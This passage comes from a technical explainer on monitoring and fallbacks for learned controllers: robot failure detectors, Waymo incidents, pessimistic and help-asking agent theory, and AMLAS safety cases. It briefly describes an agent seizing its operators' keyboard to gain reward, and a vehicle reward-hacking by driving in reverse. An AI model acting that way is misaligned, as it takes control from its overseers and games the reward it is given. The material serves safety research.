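and an alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold. For example, if successful runs take 10 seconds, 40% of the task should be left after 6 seconds. An estimate of 70% means that the robot has fallen well behind.

The researchers tested this on six simulated tasks with 600 runs, half of them failures. The AUROC for whole runs was 0.909. They also compared it with two other types of monitor. SAFE learns to predict failure from the activations in both successful and failed runs. Robometer is a separate vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that estimates the robot's progress by watching it. The table shows the share of failures each monitor had detected by a given point in the run, with thresholds that allow false alarms in 5% of successful runs.

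| Monitor | Learned from failed runs | Detected by halfway | Detected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | no | 19% | 64% |
| SAFE, with memory of earlier steps | yes | 37% | 72% |
| SAFE, without memory | yes | 8% | 77% |
| Robometer, as released | yes | 8% | 33% |
| Robometer, after further training on these tasks | yes | 34% | 72% |

Progress Probes do well for a method that needs no examples of failure, but they don't raise alarms early, and had detected nothing a quarter of the way through a run. This is partly because they measure lost time, which can rise only after the robot has lost some. The figures also count alarms raised at any point, even after the failure, so they don't show how many failures a fallback could have prevented. The test that Haider and colleagues ran, which used replays to find the last moment when an alarm would be useful, would be harder to pass.

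Speed is the monitor's clearest advantage. It takes 0.026 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 550 for Robometer. On the box-lifting arm, 550 milliseconds is about 14 steps, so a monitor that slow would use up all the warning the large box needed on average.

On a real robot arm, results varied a lot between tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded 20 runs of each of six tasks and scored every moment as before or after a failure. The AUROC was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy without spilling it, but 0.26, far worse than chance, for pouring coffee beans into a bowl. They suggest that beans sometimes spill by accident even when the robot moves normally, and that the spill takes up too little of the image to change the activations much.

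They report an overall AUROC of 0.78 for these tasks, the highest of all the monitors compared. The six listed scores average 0.72, perhaps because the overall figure pools the runs before scoring them. An older method, FAIL-Detect, has a slightly higher plain average of 0.76, although its reported overall score is 0.69. FAIL-Detect also uses the model's activations and learns only from successful runs. With 120 runs in total, the ranking is not very secure.

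### What to do after an alarm

Sending a robot no command is still an action, and its effect depends on the machine. Without a command, the box-lifting arm stops and stays where it is, but a car moving at 20 metres per second keeps rolling, and a drone with its motors off falls. The replays on the arm covered only the rest of a two-second attempt, so they don't show what should happen to a heavy box that the stopped arm is still holding.

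**Stopping** is the usual choice for machines that can, but a stopped machine may be in the way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026), more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped because of what police called a system malfunction. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger saw an on-screen message that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries.

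Sometimes a machine fails to stop when stopping is the right response. In April 2026, an empty car run by the US company Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. The car detected the water in time, so only its response failed. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from places where fast roads were likely to flood.

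The ring road and the flood call for opposite responses, so neither a fallback that always stops nor one that always slows down and continues is right for both. The car needs some information about its surroundings to choose between these responses, but it may have raised the alarm because it could not interpret its surroundings.

**A simpler controller** might steer a car to the shoulder instead of just stopping it, or keep a drone flying slowly with fewer functions. Engineers can analyse such a controller more thoroughly than a learned policy, as in the Simplex arrangement. But it still needs reliable sensor readings. If a dirty camera triggered the alarm, a fallback that uses the same camera will also receive unreliable images, so it may need its own sensors. Sinha and colleagues add that someone has to show that the fallback creates no new hazards, such as landing a drone on a busy road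 when it can no longer rely on its vision.

For a robot arm, they suggest comparing the policy's grip with one computed by an older, well-understood method, or declining to pick up unfamiliar objects. Declining is safer than letting go halfway, but it works only if the object looks unfamiliar before contact, and the heavy box does not.

**Handing over to a person** brings in knowledge that the machine lacks, but takes time. The arm needed between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds of warning on average, which is hardly enough for someone to look at a screen. In practice, a person can take over only after another fallback has brought the machine to a state in which it can safely wait.

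Whether an alarm helps also depends on somebody being free to respond. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every ten hours and every request takes two minutes. On average, between three and four people are busy, so a staff of ten can easily handle the requests. If one event makes all 1,000 cars ask for help at once, the same ten people need more than three hours to answer them all.

Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a substation fire cut the power to traffic lights. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the US magazine Fast Company, explains that Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a junction where cars stop and take turns. Many cars instead froze and requested help, which overwhelmed the remote staff. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day, and people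 had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters on their way to the substation. Each stop might have been a reasonable response to confusion on its own, but an assessment that treats alarms as independent does not account for an event that sets off many of them at once.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars had trouble with both detection and response in freeway construction zones. The sources don't describe Waymo's driving software as an RL agent, but the cars operate in an open world, and their safety depends on recognising a situation in time and responding well.

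In the first incidents, in April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. If the second is correct, a better detector alone would not have been enough. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights in May.

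The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better and give them more priority. It made the car slow down when it might be in one, a graded response that does not require certainty. The company also arranged more remote assistance and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic the next day. Waymo then narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered coned-off lanes, according to Waymo's filing, as reported in Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11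 nouveaux incidents*. There had now been 11 such incidents since the beginning of October, none of which caused a collision or an injury.

On 11 November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides in all its other markets the same day. It continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

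The cars may still be safer than human drivers overall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites Waymo's own figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. But cars with a low average crash rate can still fail repeatedly in one kind of situation, and construction workers are particularly exposed to that kind.

Closed lanes were also a known hazard by then. Waymo had recorded incidents, found likely causes, changed the software and added human help, but cars still entered closed lanes a few months later. Something similar may have happened with stopped school buses, as the Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations under investigation came after Waymo had installed its remedy. The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision at a junction where a police officer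 was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from view.

The new recall for closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent fix. In the meantime, it is keeping its driverless cars off freeways. A map is enough to show which roads are freeways, so this restriction doesn't depend on recognising a closed lane in time.

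## Agents that ask for help or assume the worst

Two lines of theory build caution into the agent's own decisions, whereas a monitor with a fallback leaves the policy unchanged and overrides it from outside. In one, the agent plans for the worst of the worlds it still considers plausible. In the other, it asks for help when its situation is too unlike those it has asked about before. Both agents get help from a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that can choose the action when asked.

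### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that learns throughout its life, without resets. It starts with a collection of *world-models*, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history of actions, observations and rewards. The agent weights each model and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predict well gain weight.

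A number β between 0 and 1 sets the degree of pessimism. At each step the agent ranks the models by weight and keeps the top ones until their weights add up to more than β. If M_β is this set and V(π, ν) is the expected return of policy π in world ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

min V(π, ν) over all ν in M_β.

Suppose a warehouse robot can take its usual aisle or a new shortcut, and has three world-models.

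| World-model | Weight | Value of the usual aisle | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the shortcut is clear | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B: something often blocks the shortcut | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C: the floor of the shortcut gives way | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

On average, the shortcut is worth 0.75 and the aisle 0.57. With β at 0.8, models A and B are enough to fill the set. The worst case is 0.7 for the shortcut and 0.5 for the aisle, so the robot takes the shortcut. With β at 0.95, the set also includes C. The worst case for the shortcut then drops to 0, so the robot stays in the aisle.

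Left to itself, the more pessimistic robot would never find out whether the floor holds. This is why it has a mentor. The agent also keeps weights on models of how the mentor behaves. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates the value X that this mentor would achieve in this world. It asks for help if

X > Y + Z,

where Y is the worst-case value of its own best policy and Z is a random positive number, for instance between 0 and 2. It also asks whenever Y is 0.

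In the example, Y is 0.5. If the agent draws world A and a mentor who takes the shortcut, X is 0.9 and the agent has a 20% chance of asking for help. If it thinks the mentor is equally likely to take either route, its chance of asking over all draws is about 9%. Suppose the mentor then sends the robot down the shortcut and the robot earns a reward. Model C predicted no reward, so its weight falls to zero, and from then on the robot takes the shortcut by itself.

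Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero, but they do not say how soon. The comparison starts from whatever situation the agent has reached, so it ignores earlier losses. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one of their examples, heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

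### Why the agent respects precedent

The main safety result concerns an event E that has never happened. E can be any set of histories that end with an action, and nobody has to describe it to the agent. The theorem states that

P(the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w_E.

Here w_E is the initial weight of a world-model that behaves exactly like the true world until E happens, then gives no reward from that point on.

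The proof relies on the twin and the true world making the same predictions until E happens, so no observation before then can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the set of models that the agent considers. Any action that brings about E then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent picks an action with a positive worst-case value if there is one, and otherwise asks the mentor. Misleading observations could still push the true world and its twin out of the set, but a standard inequality limits this risk. For example, the probability that the weight of the true world ever falls to a hundredth of its initial value is at most 1%.

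The theorem requires the agent's collection to contain both the true world and the twin for E. Cohen and Hutter ensure that it contains the twin by including every world-model that a program can run within chosen limits on time and memory. The theorem then covers every event that a program can recognise within corresponding limits. Engineers therefore need an upper bound on the time and memory it takes to recognise a catastrophe, but they don't need to define the catastrophe.

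They also need a β extremely close to 1. If the twin's initial weight is one in a million, a β of 0.999999 guarantees nothing. For a 99% guarantee, 1 − β has to be 10⁻⁸. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose every action for an initial period, which could raise the weight of the true world before the agent takes over.

An event is a set of histories, so the agent's sensors limit the theorem just as they limit a detector. If glass jars break without changing any sensor reading, no event E covers the breakage.

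### What pessimism costs

Nobody can compute weights for such a large collection of programs. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an idealisation that is tractable only with very simple collections of models.

The agent is also reluctant to do anything for the first time, good or bad. The collection contains a twin in which reward ends when the robot first uses a new charging point, and another in which it ends when the robot first opens an emergency exit. When β is high, the agent won't take either action until the mentor has chosen it. A reader of *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, a forum post about the paper, objected that such an agent would not take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. If the warehouse were on fire, the robot would probably not leave by an exit it had never used unless the mentor sent it.

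Cohen acknowledges in his post, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human. In a reply, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah welcomed the idea that an agent could use its own uncertainty to decide when to defer, without a separate anomaly detector. But he was unsure whether any method that uses no information about human values could both rule out every catastrophe and be useful enough to replace other techniques.

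The theorem limits what the agent causes, but disasters can still happen for other reasons. If a pallet is about to fall whatever the robot does, every action completes the event, every worst-case value is 0, and the agent asks the mentor. The pallet still falls, but the theorem holds because the mentor chose the action.

Delayed harm is harder to cover because the theorem concerns actions that cause E immediately. Cohen points out that "taking an action that will eventually cause E with at least a certain probability" is also an event, and that it happens as soon as the agent acts. But a program may need far more time or memory to recognise this event than to recognise E, which could put the program outside the chosen limits.

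Less pessimism than the theorem requires may be enough to avoid some dangers. Cohen and Hutter imagine operators who type in the agent's rewards. In one world-model the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in another it depends on which keys someone presses. An ordinary agent that gives enough weight to the second model would gain by seizing the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would give this plan a low worst-case value, because in the first model it would displease the operators. Cohen thinks a much lower β would be enough here, but he offers this as an intuition, not a proof.

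### A filter that believes the most alarming theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar idea into a safety filter. The filter keeps the theories that are probable enough given the data, finds the one that predicts the highest probability of harm from a proposed action, and rejects the action if that probability is above a limit. If the true theory is among those kept, the filter cannot underestimate the probability of harm.

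They tested it on a game with ten actions, whose average rewards depend on a hidden pattern of ten zeros and ones. There are only 1,024 possible patterns, so the computer could weigh each one exactly. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game, so earning reward conflicted with safety.

A setting α determined how probable a theory had to be for the filter to keep it. The filter rarely rejected an action when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent, but as α approached 0 it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it performed about as well as a filter that averaged the theories' predictions, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The proof gives 95% confidence when α is below 0.05/1,024 (about 0.00005), a very cautious setting. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor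 who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it.

### When occasional questions are not enough

The other line of theory does without weights on complete world-models. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent faces T states in turn and in each one either acts or asks the mentor. Let μₜ(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s avoids catastrophe at step t, if none has happened before. The probability of getting through the whole run is then the product

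μ₁(s₁, a₁) × μ₂(s₂, a₂) × … × μ_T(s_T, a_T).

The agent never observes these probabilities, just as a driver who gets home safely does not learn how likely a crash was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. The aim is for the agent to be almost as safe as the mentor while asking about a shrinking share of the states.

In general this is impossible. Suppose the states are random numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle.

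Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the others it has to guess, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. At an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per mistake, its probability of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would have run no risk.

Plaut and colleagues prove that this holds for every algorithm. If the share of steps on which the agent asks a question goes to zero as the number of steps T grows, the worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1, even if the agent knows all the states in advance. For catastrophe to be this likely, the number of sections has to be much larger than the number of questions, so that most sections remain unknown, and much smaller than the number of steps. With a million sections in the example, each mistake would be a hundred times less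 risky and the agent would probably survive.

### Similar states and a learnable mentor

The agent fails in this example because the mentor's choices have no pattern across sections. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of states on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. Policies of the form "slow down if the load is heavier than some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold makes the robot slow down for the lighter of two loads but not for the heavier. In the example where the agent fails, the possible policies have a VC dimension of 10,000.

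A finite VC dimension is enough if probability cannot concentrate on a few awkward states, such as boxes that weigh exactly 412.37 grams. If an opponent can choose each state, a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, must be finite.

The theory also needs the assumption of local generalisation between similar states. Stated exactly, if m is the mentor's policy, then for any two states s and s′

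|μₜ(s, m(s)) − μₜ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖.

If an agent in state s uses the mentor's advice for s′, its risk changes by at most L times the distance between the two states. For example, if L is 0.1 per centimetre and the states are a millimetre apart, the risk changes by at most one percentage point.

The inequality depends on how engineers describe the states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk instead jumps at 3 millimetres, size is a poor measure of similarity, and a better description would put the two spots far apart.

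Their algorithm, in its 2025 version, works as follows:

1. A learning program proposes an action by a weighted vote of candidate policies.
2. The agent looks through the states in which unfamiliarity made it ask earlier, and finds the closest one where the mentor recommended this same action.
3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and adds it to its list.
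4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. At random steps it also asks the mentor in order to learn, and reduces the weight of every candidate policy that disagrees with the answer.

The vote limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much risk each one adds. After M mistakes, the total added risk is at most M × L × ε. With 20 mistakes and the numbers above, this limit is 0.2. Engineers can halve the limit by halving ε, but the agent then has to ask more often. The number of questions needed to cover the space grows like (1/ε)ⁿ for states made of n numbers. With 25 numbers, halving ε multiplies this part of the bound by about 34 million.

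### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything else. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world with irreversible errors, and the 2025 paper shows that it can. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start. An agent that lands in Hell in the "Heaven or Hell" problem is therefore judged against everything the mentor would have earned in Heaven.

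The proof splits this shortfall in two by considering what the mentor would earn in the states that the agent has reached. One part of the shortfall comes from being in worse states than the mentor would be in, and the other from choosing worse actions there. Local generalisation now has to hold for the transition probabilities as well. Avoiding catastrophe then stands for avoiding transitions that the mentor's actions would not have produced. If R bounds the total added risk of these, the first part is at most T × R, because a wrong turn can cost the reward of every later step. The second part is at most R. Together,

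shortfall ≤ (T + 1) × R.

When R is 0.001, the agent loses at most about 10 of a possible 10,000 units of reward over 10,000 steps, and the algorithm needs no changes.

R shrinks very slowly when states consist of many numbers. The table shows the bounds for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Quantity | Growth with T | 2 numbers per state | 25 numbers per state |
|---|---|---|---|
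| Total added risk of catastrophe | T^(−1/(2n+2)) | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Total shortfall in reward | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | 100,000 | 770,000 |
| Total number of questions | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | 100,000 | 770,000 |

For the robot arm's 25 numbers, the bounds on the average shortfall per step and on the share of steps with questions both fall only to 0.77 of their scale. The bound on questions is still better than the 2024 algorithm's, which falls only to 0.87. The bounds on risk and reward also contain the logarithm of T, which is about 14 here. Unless the other constants are small, this makes the bound on the shortfall larger than the total reward available, so it guarantees nothing.

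Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded data could improve these worst-case bounds, because the agent would not have to ask questions across the whole space.

### What the mentor has to provide

The asking-for-help theorems guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with 99.999% probability at each step has only about 1 chance in 22,000 of avoiding it for a million steps, so matching that mentor would not make an agent safe. For a 99% chance of lasting that long, the mentor's risk per step has to be about one in 100 million. Plaut, Zhu and Russell write that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

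The mentor must also answer every question before the agent acts, and must follow a fixed policy from the known class, so a person who gets tired or changes their mind does not qualify.

Cohen and Hutter allow a wider range of mentors. The mentor may act at random and take the entire history into account, as long as the agent's collection of mentor-models includes the mentor's actual policy. The precedent theorem exempts the mentor's own actions. Cohen and Hutter also see an advantage in using a mentor rather than a supervisor who watches the agent and intervenes. The mentor only has to act sensibly, while a supervisor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one so complicated that they would never carry it out themselves.

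*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent with no mentor. The agent can follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount, or do nothing and earn 0. The policy's reward is positive in the most familiar situation and changes at a limited rate with the distance between situations. The agent follows the policy only in situations that are not too far from the most familiar one, and only where past results have not shown the policy to be harmful. If the situations keep coming from the same source, the agent's average shortfall goes to zero over time.

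Liaw and Plaut also show that an agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss if extreme situations are common enough. If every situation is far from the familiar one, even a cautious agent can find out whether acting is safe only by risking a disaster, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Their guarantee again weakens exponentially with the number of dimensions, and it assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which is untrue for a fast-moving car.

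### Similarity as a detection problem

The check in step 2 of the algorithm is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that an existing detector's score could replace the distance. The theory in the 2025 paper requires the agent to calculate distances perfectly. The paper compares this to having a perfect OOD detector, which it calls a major open problem.

The algorithm needs less information from its detector than some monitors do, because it uses only the distance to earlier questions with the same answer. It does not need to know L. But it can't detect a difference that its readings don't show. The heavy box at rest gives the same readings as a normal one, so the distance between them is zero and the arm does not ask for help. If the mentor has only those readings too, both may drop the box, and by the theory's measure the agent has done nothing wrong. If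 the mentor can read the weight on a label, the mentor's choice no longer depends only on the state, and the theorem does not apply.

The pessimistic agent relies on its collection of models instead of a measure of distance. That collection has to contain the true world and a twin of it for every event that matters.

Experiments with simpler agents suggest that knowing when to ask is hard in practice. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that has to reach a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. They let the agent ask for help from a second agent, trained on the new levels, whenever the first was uncertain which action to take or an anomaly detector gave a high score.

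Help improved the results under every method. But the uncertainty-based methods mostly led the agent to ask for help when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than any of those methods, and about as well as the best version of the anomaly detector, probably because the random requests came earlier.

The researchers also trained programs on the new levels themselves to decide when to ask for help, and found that much better timing was possible. A program that received the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. One that received only the agent's internal numbers asked more often when the coin was absent, mainly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all. The agent could succeed in training by going right, so its network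 did not need to represent the coin. A detector that relies on such a network's internal numbers cannot detect that the coin has moved.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. Each method decided at every step whether the agent or an expert should be in control, and was penalized for using the expert. No method was best in more than three environments. In several environments, asking for help at random, at a well-chosen rate, beat more sophisticated methods. Simple measures of the agent's confidence did significantly better than an OOD detector in 10 of the 19 environments. In 10 environments, programs trained with access to the test conditions and the expert did substantially better than the best ordinary method. The experts were programs, so unlike people they did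 not tire or need time to understand the situation.

Language-model agents can also learn when to consult a stronger model. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), agents learned to ask for advice in only 4 to 9 of 24 kinds of state. In software tasks, more than half of the consultations came just before the agent delivered its work. In dialogue tasks, 82% came earlier, during reasoning. Mistakes in dialogue often produce no error message, so an agent that waits for one may ask too late or not at all. Explicit errors were so rare in the dialogue tasks that some states containing them never came up in training, so the agent could not learn whether to ask in those states.

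## What a safety case can claim when the list of dangers is incomplete

Before a robot with a monitor or a mentor is deployed, someone has to judge whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. The safety case presents that evidence as an argument, which engineers often draw as a tree in *Goal Structuring Notation*. At the top is one broad claim, such as that the delivery vehicle's risk of hitting an obstacle is acceptably low. Engineers split each claim into narrower ones until every branch ends in evidence a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report, and attach assumptions to the claims that depend on them.

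The substitution argument fits this form, but its five premises need different evidence.

| Premise | Evidence engineers can offer | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody can list or try everything | Size of the state space, rarity of dangerous events | Whether the system is safe; it only explains the need for a monitor |
| 2. The policy is acceptably safe in familiar situations | Tests and model checking under training conditions | Weak spots that averages hide |
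| 3. The monitor detects departures | Tests on kinds of event held out from its design | Kinds that nobody simulated |
| 4. Alarms come early enough and are rarely false | Replays that find the last useful moment, and clean runs | Whether deployment will resemble the replays |
| 5. The fallback is safe | Tests that start the fallback where alarms occur | Events that disable the fallback as well |

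### Building the case for familiar situations

Most of the support for the second premise comes from ordinary development work. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides this work into six stages, each of which adds part of the argument and the evidence for it. If a stage fails, the developers go back to an earlier one. AMLAS mainly addresses models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL, using their simulated delivery vehicle as a worked example.

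The *scoping* stage produces three requirements for the vehicle, covering whether it reaches the goal, how long it spends in unsafe zones, and collisions. Both versions of AMLAS assume that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct and leave their justification to another part of the safety case. No later stage is designed to find a danger that the hazard study overlooked.

The *requirements* stage restates these demands in terms developers can test. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car has to identify pedestrians correctly when it is 50 metres from a crossing. For the image-recognition model, this means the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. An RL action is harder to judge on its own, so Imrie and colleagues apply requirements to whole sequences of actions. They also tell developers which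 requirements may conflict with reaching the goal, since the shortest route may lead through an unsafe zone.

The *data* stage deals with coverage. An RL agent generates its own data by acting, so this stage produces plans for training and testing instead of a dataset. If training uses a simulator, it has to reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating environment and supply inputs like those of the real sensors. The training plan has to make the agent explore, and revisit states where necessary. For the vehicle, the plan places every object at random and lets attempts run for 500 steps, although the energy lasts only 250, so that the agent sees more of the environment. A separate team writes a verification plan that the developers may not see. The simulator and both plans cover only the environment that someone has described.

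In the *learning* stage, the developers design the reward. The vehicle's reward at each step is

R = β × (reduction in distance to the goal) − cost,

where β is a scaling factor and the cost is 0.1 in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. Twenty steps in the zones cost 2 in total, a fifth of a collision. The twenty-first step costs no more than the first, so the reward does not contain the limit of 20 steps. An agent can also collect reward in ways its designers didn't want, which is called *reward hacking*. For example, the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage its load. Testers therefore have to measure the requirements directly.

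In the *verification* stage, the separate team ran 500 trials with random positions and 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. They also built a simplified probability model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 trials and used a program to calculate how often that model meets the requirements.

| Measure | Required | Developers' tests | Random trials | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
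|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 per mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collided with the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Random placement in training includes such starts, and they lie within the operational design domain. An out-of-distribution detector would therefore not be expected to flag them, so the second premise fails in these cases. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the data stage to reconsider the plans.

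The passes are also less certain than they look. A success rate of 60.8% in 500 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 65%. An average of 15.5 steps in the zones does not show that the vehicle stays within 20 on every mission. The average would be the same if the vehicle was in the zones for no steps on half its missions and for 31 steps on the other half.

The *deployment* stage would test the policy in the complete system, including the tasks before and after each drive. Developers would log the sequence of states leading to each error, because the action that caused a crash may have come many steps earlier. If they traced errors to particular actions, they could add a shield to replace those actions. The vehicle never properly reached this stage, and the worked example includes no detector for unfamiliar situations.

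### Reasons to believe the rest of the argument

An argument can be well organised and still rest on a poor test. Haider and colleagues therefore want a separate *confidence argument*, which gives reasons to believe the safety argument. It covers three points:

- **Context:** do the engineers understand the system's boundaries and the ways in which unknown events could show up?
- **Evidence:** do the tests show that the detector can recognise such events?
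- **Inference:** do the detector, its threshold and the fallback together reduce harm?

A warehouse experiment illustrates all three. Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated vehicle to avoid blue and dark red obstacles, then tested it with green ones of different shapes. An autoencoder trained only on images with the original obstacles scored how unfamiliar each image was. In about 70 episodes, very few episodes without a crash had high scores. Some crashes had high scores and others had low ones.

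The autoencoder did not fully reproduce the texture of the floor. The researchers considered this minor in their warehouse but noted that it would matter if the floor could have oil, cracks or holes. Whether it can depends on the context and cannot be determined from the scores. The evidence is also limited because the researchers scored the last image of each episode, and a high score at the moment of a crash does not show that the detector would have given any warning. No fallback took over in the experiment, so the results do not support an inference from detection to reduced harm.

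*Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which reviewers look for *defeaters*, reasons why a step in the safety argument might fail, such as an incomplete description of the environment or tests that leave out unusual cases. Reviewers become more confident in the argument as they show each defeater to be unlikely or unimportant. This gives reviews a useful structure, but people have to think of the defeaters, so that list may be incomplete for the same reasons as the list of dangers.

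### Writing a detector requirement

A detector's tests provide little evidence if nobody has said what result would be a failure. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, so that both numbers apply at the same threshold.

For the robot arm, a requirement might read:

*In attempts with boxes up to 20 times the training weight that would otherwise end in a preventable drop, the detector shall raise an alarm in time for stopping the arm to prevent the drop in at least 90% of cases. At the same threshold, it shall interrupt no more than 1% of attempts under training conditions.*

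These percentages are only examples. The wording is more precise than "90% detection at 1% false alarms" because it counts attempts instead of time steps, defines a positive as a dangerous attempt instead of an unfamiliar reading, and gives no credit for late alarms. PEDM would fail, as it gave timely warning of only 43% of the heavy-box drops. To pass with 95% confidence, a detector would have to give timely warning of 29 out of 29 such drops, or at least 45 out of 46.

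The requirement covers only heavy boxes, so engineers would have to write others for spheres or moving boxes.

Eilers and colleagues show how a target can guide development. They trained an ensemble of agents to cross a grid with ten obstacles, then added an obstacle of an unfamiliar type. A monitor flagged the situation as uncertain when the agents disagreed about the next move. This reduced the average probability of hitting the new obstacle from 4.2% to 0.39%. A target of 0.3% would have required another round of development, and an improved monitor achieved 0.25%. False alarms stayed at about 11%, which a further round would have had to address. These figures assume a perfect fallback, meaning that the agent always avoids the obstacle after an alarm.

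### How much risk remains

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a robot meets something unfamiliar in 1 of 1,000 episodes, and 40% of those episodes would end in harm if nothing intervened. The detector raises an alarm in time in 60% of them, and the fallback then prevents the harm 90% of the time. Without the monitor, the risk is

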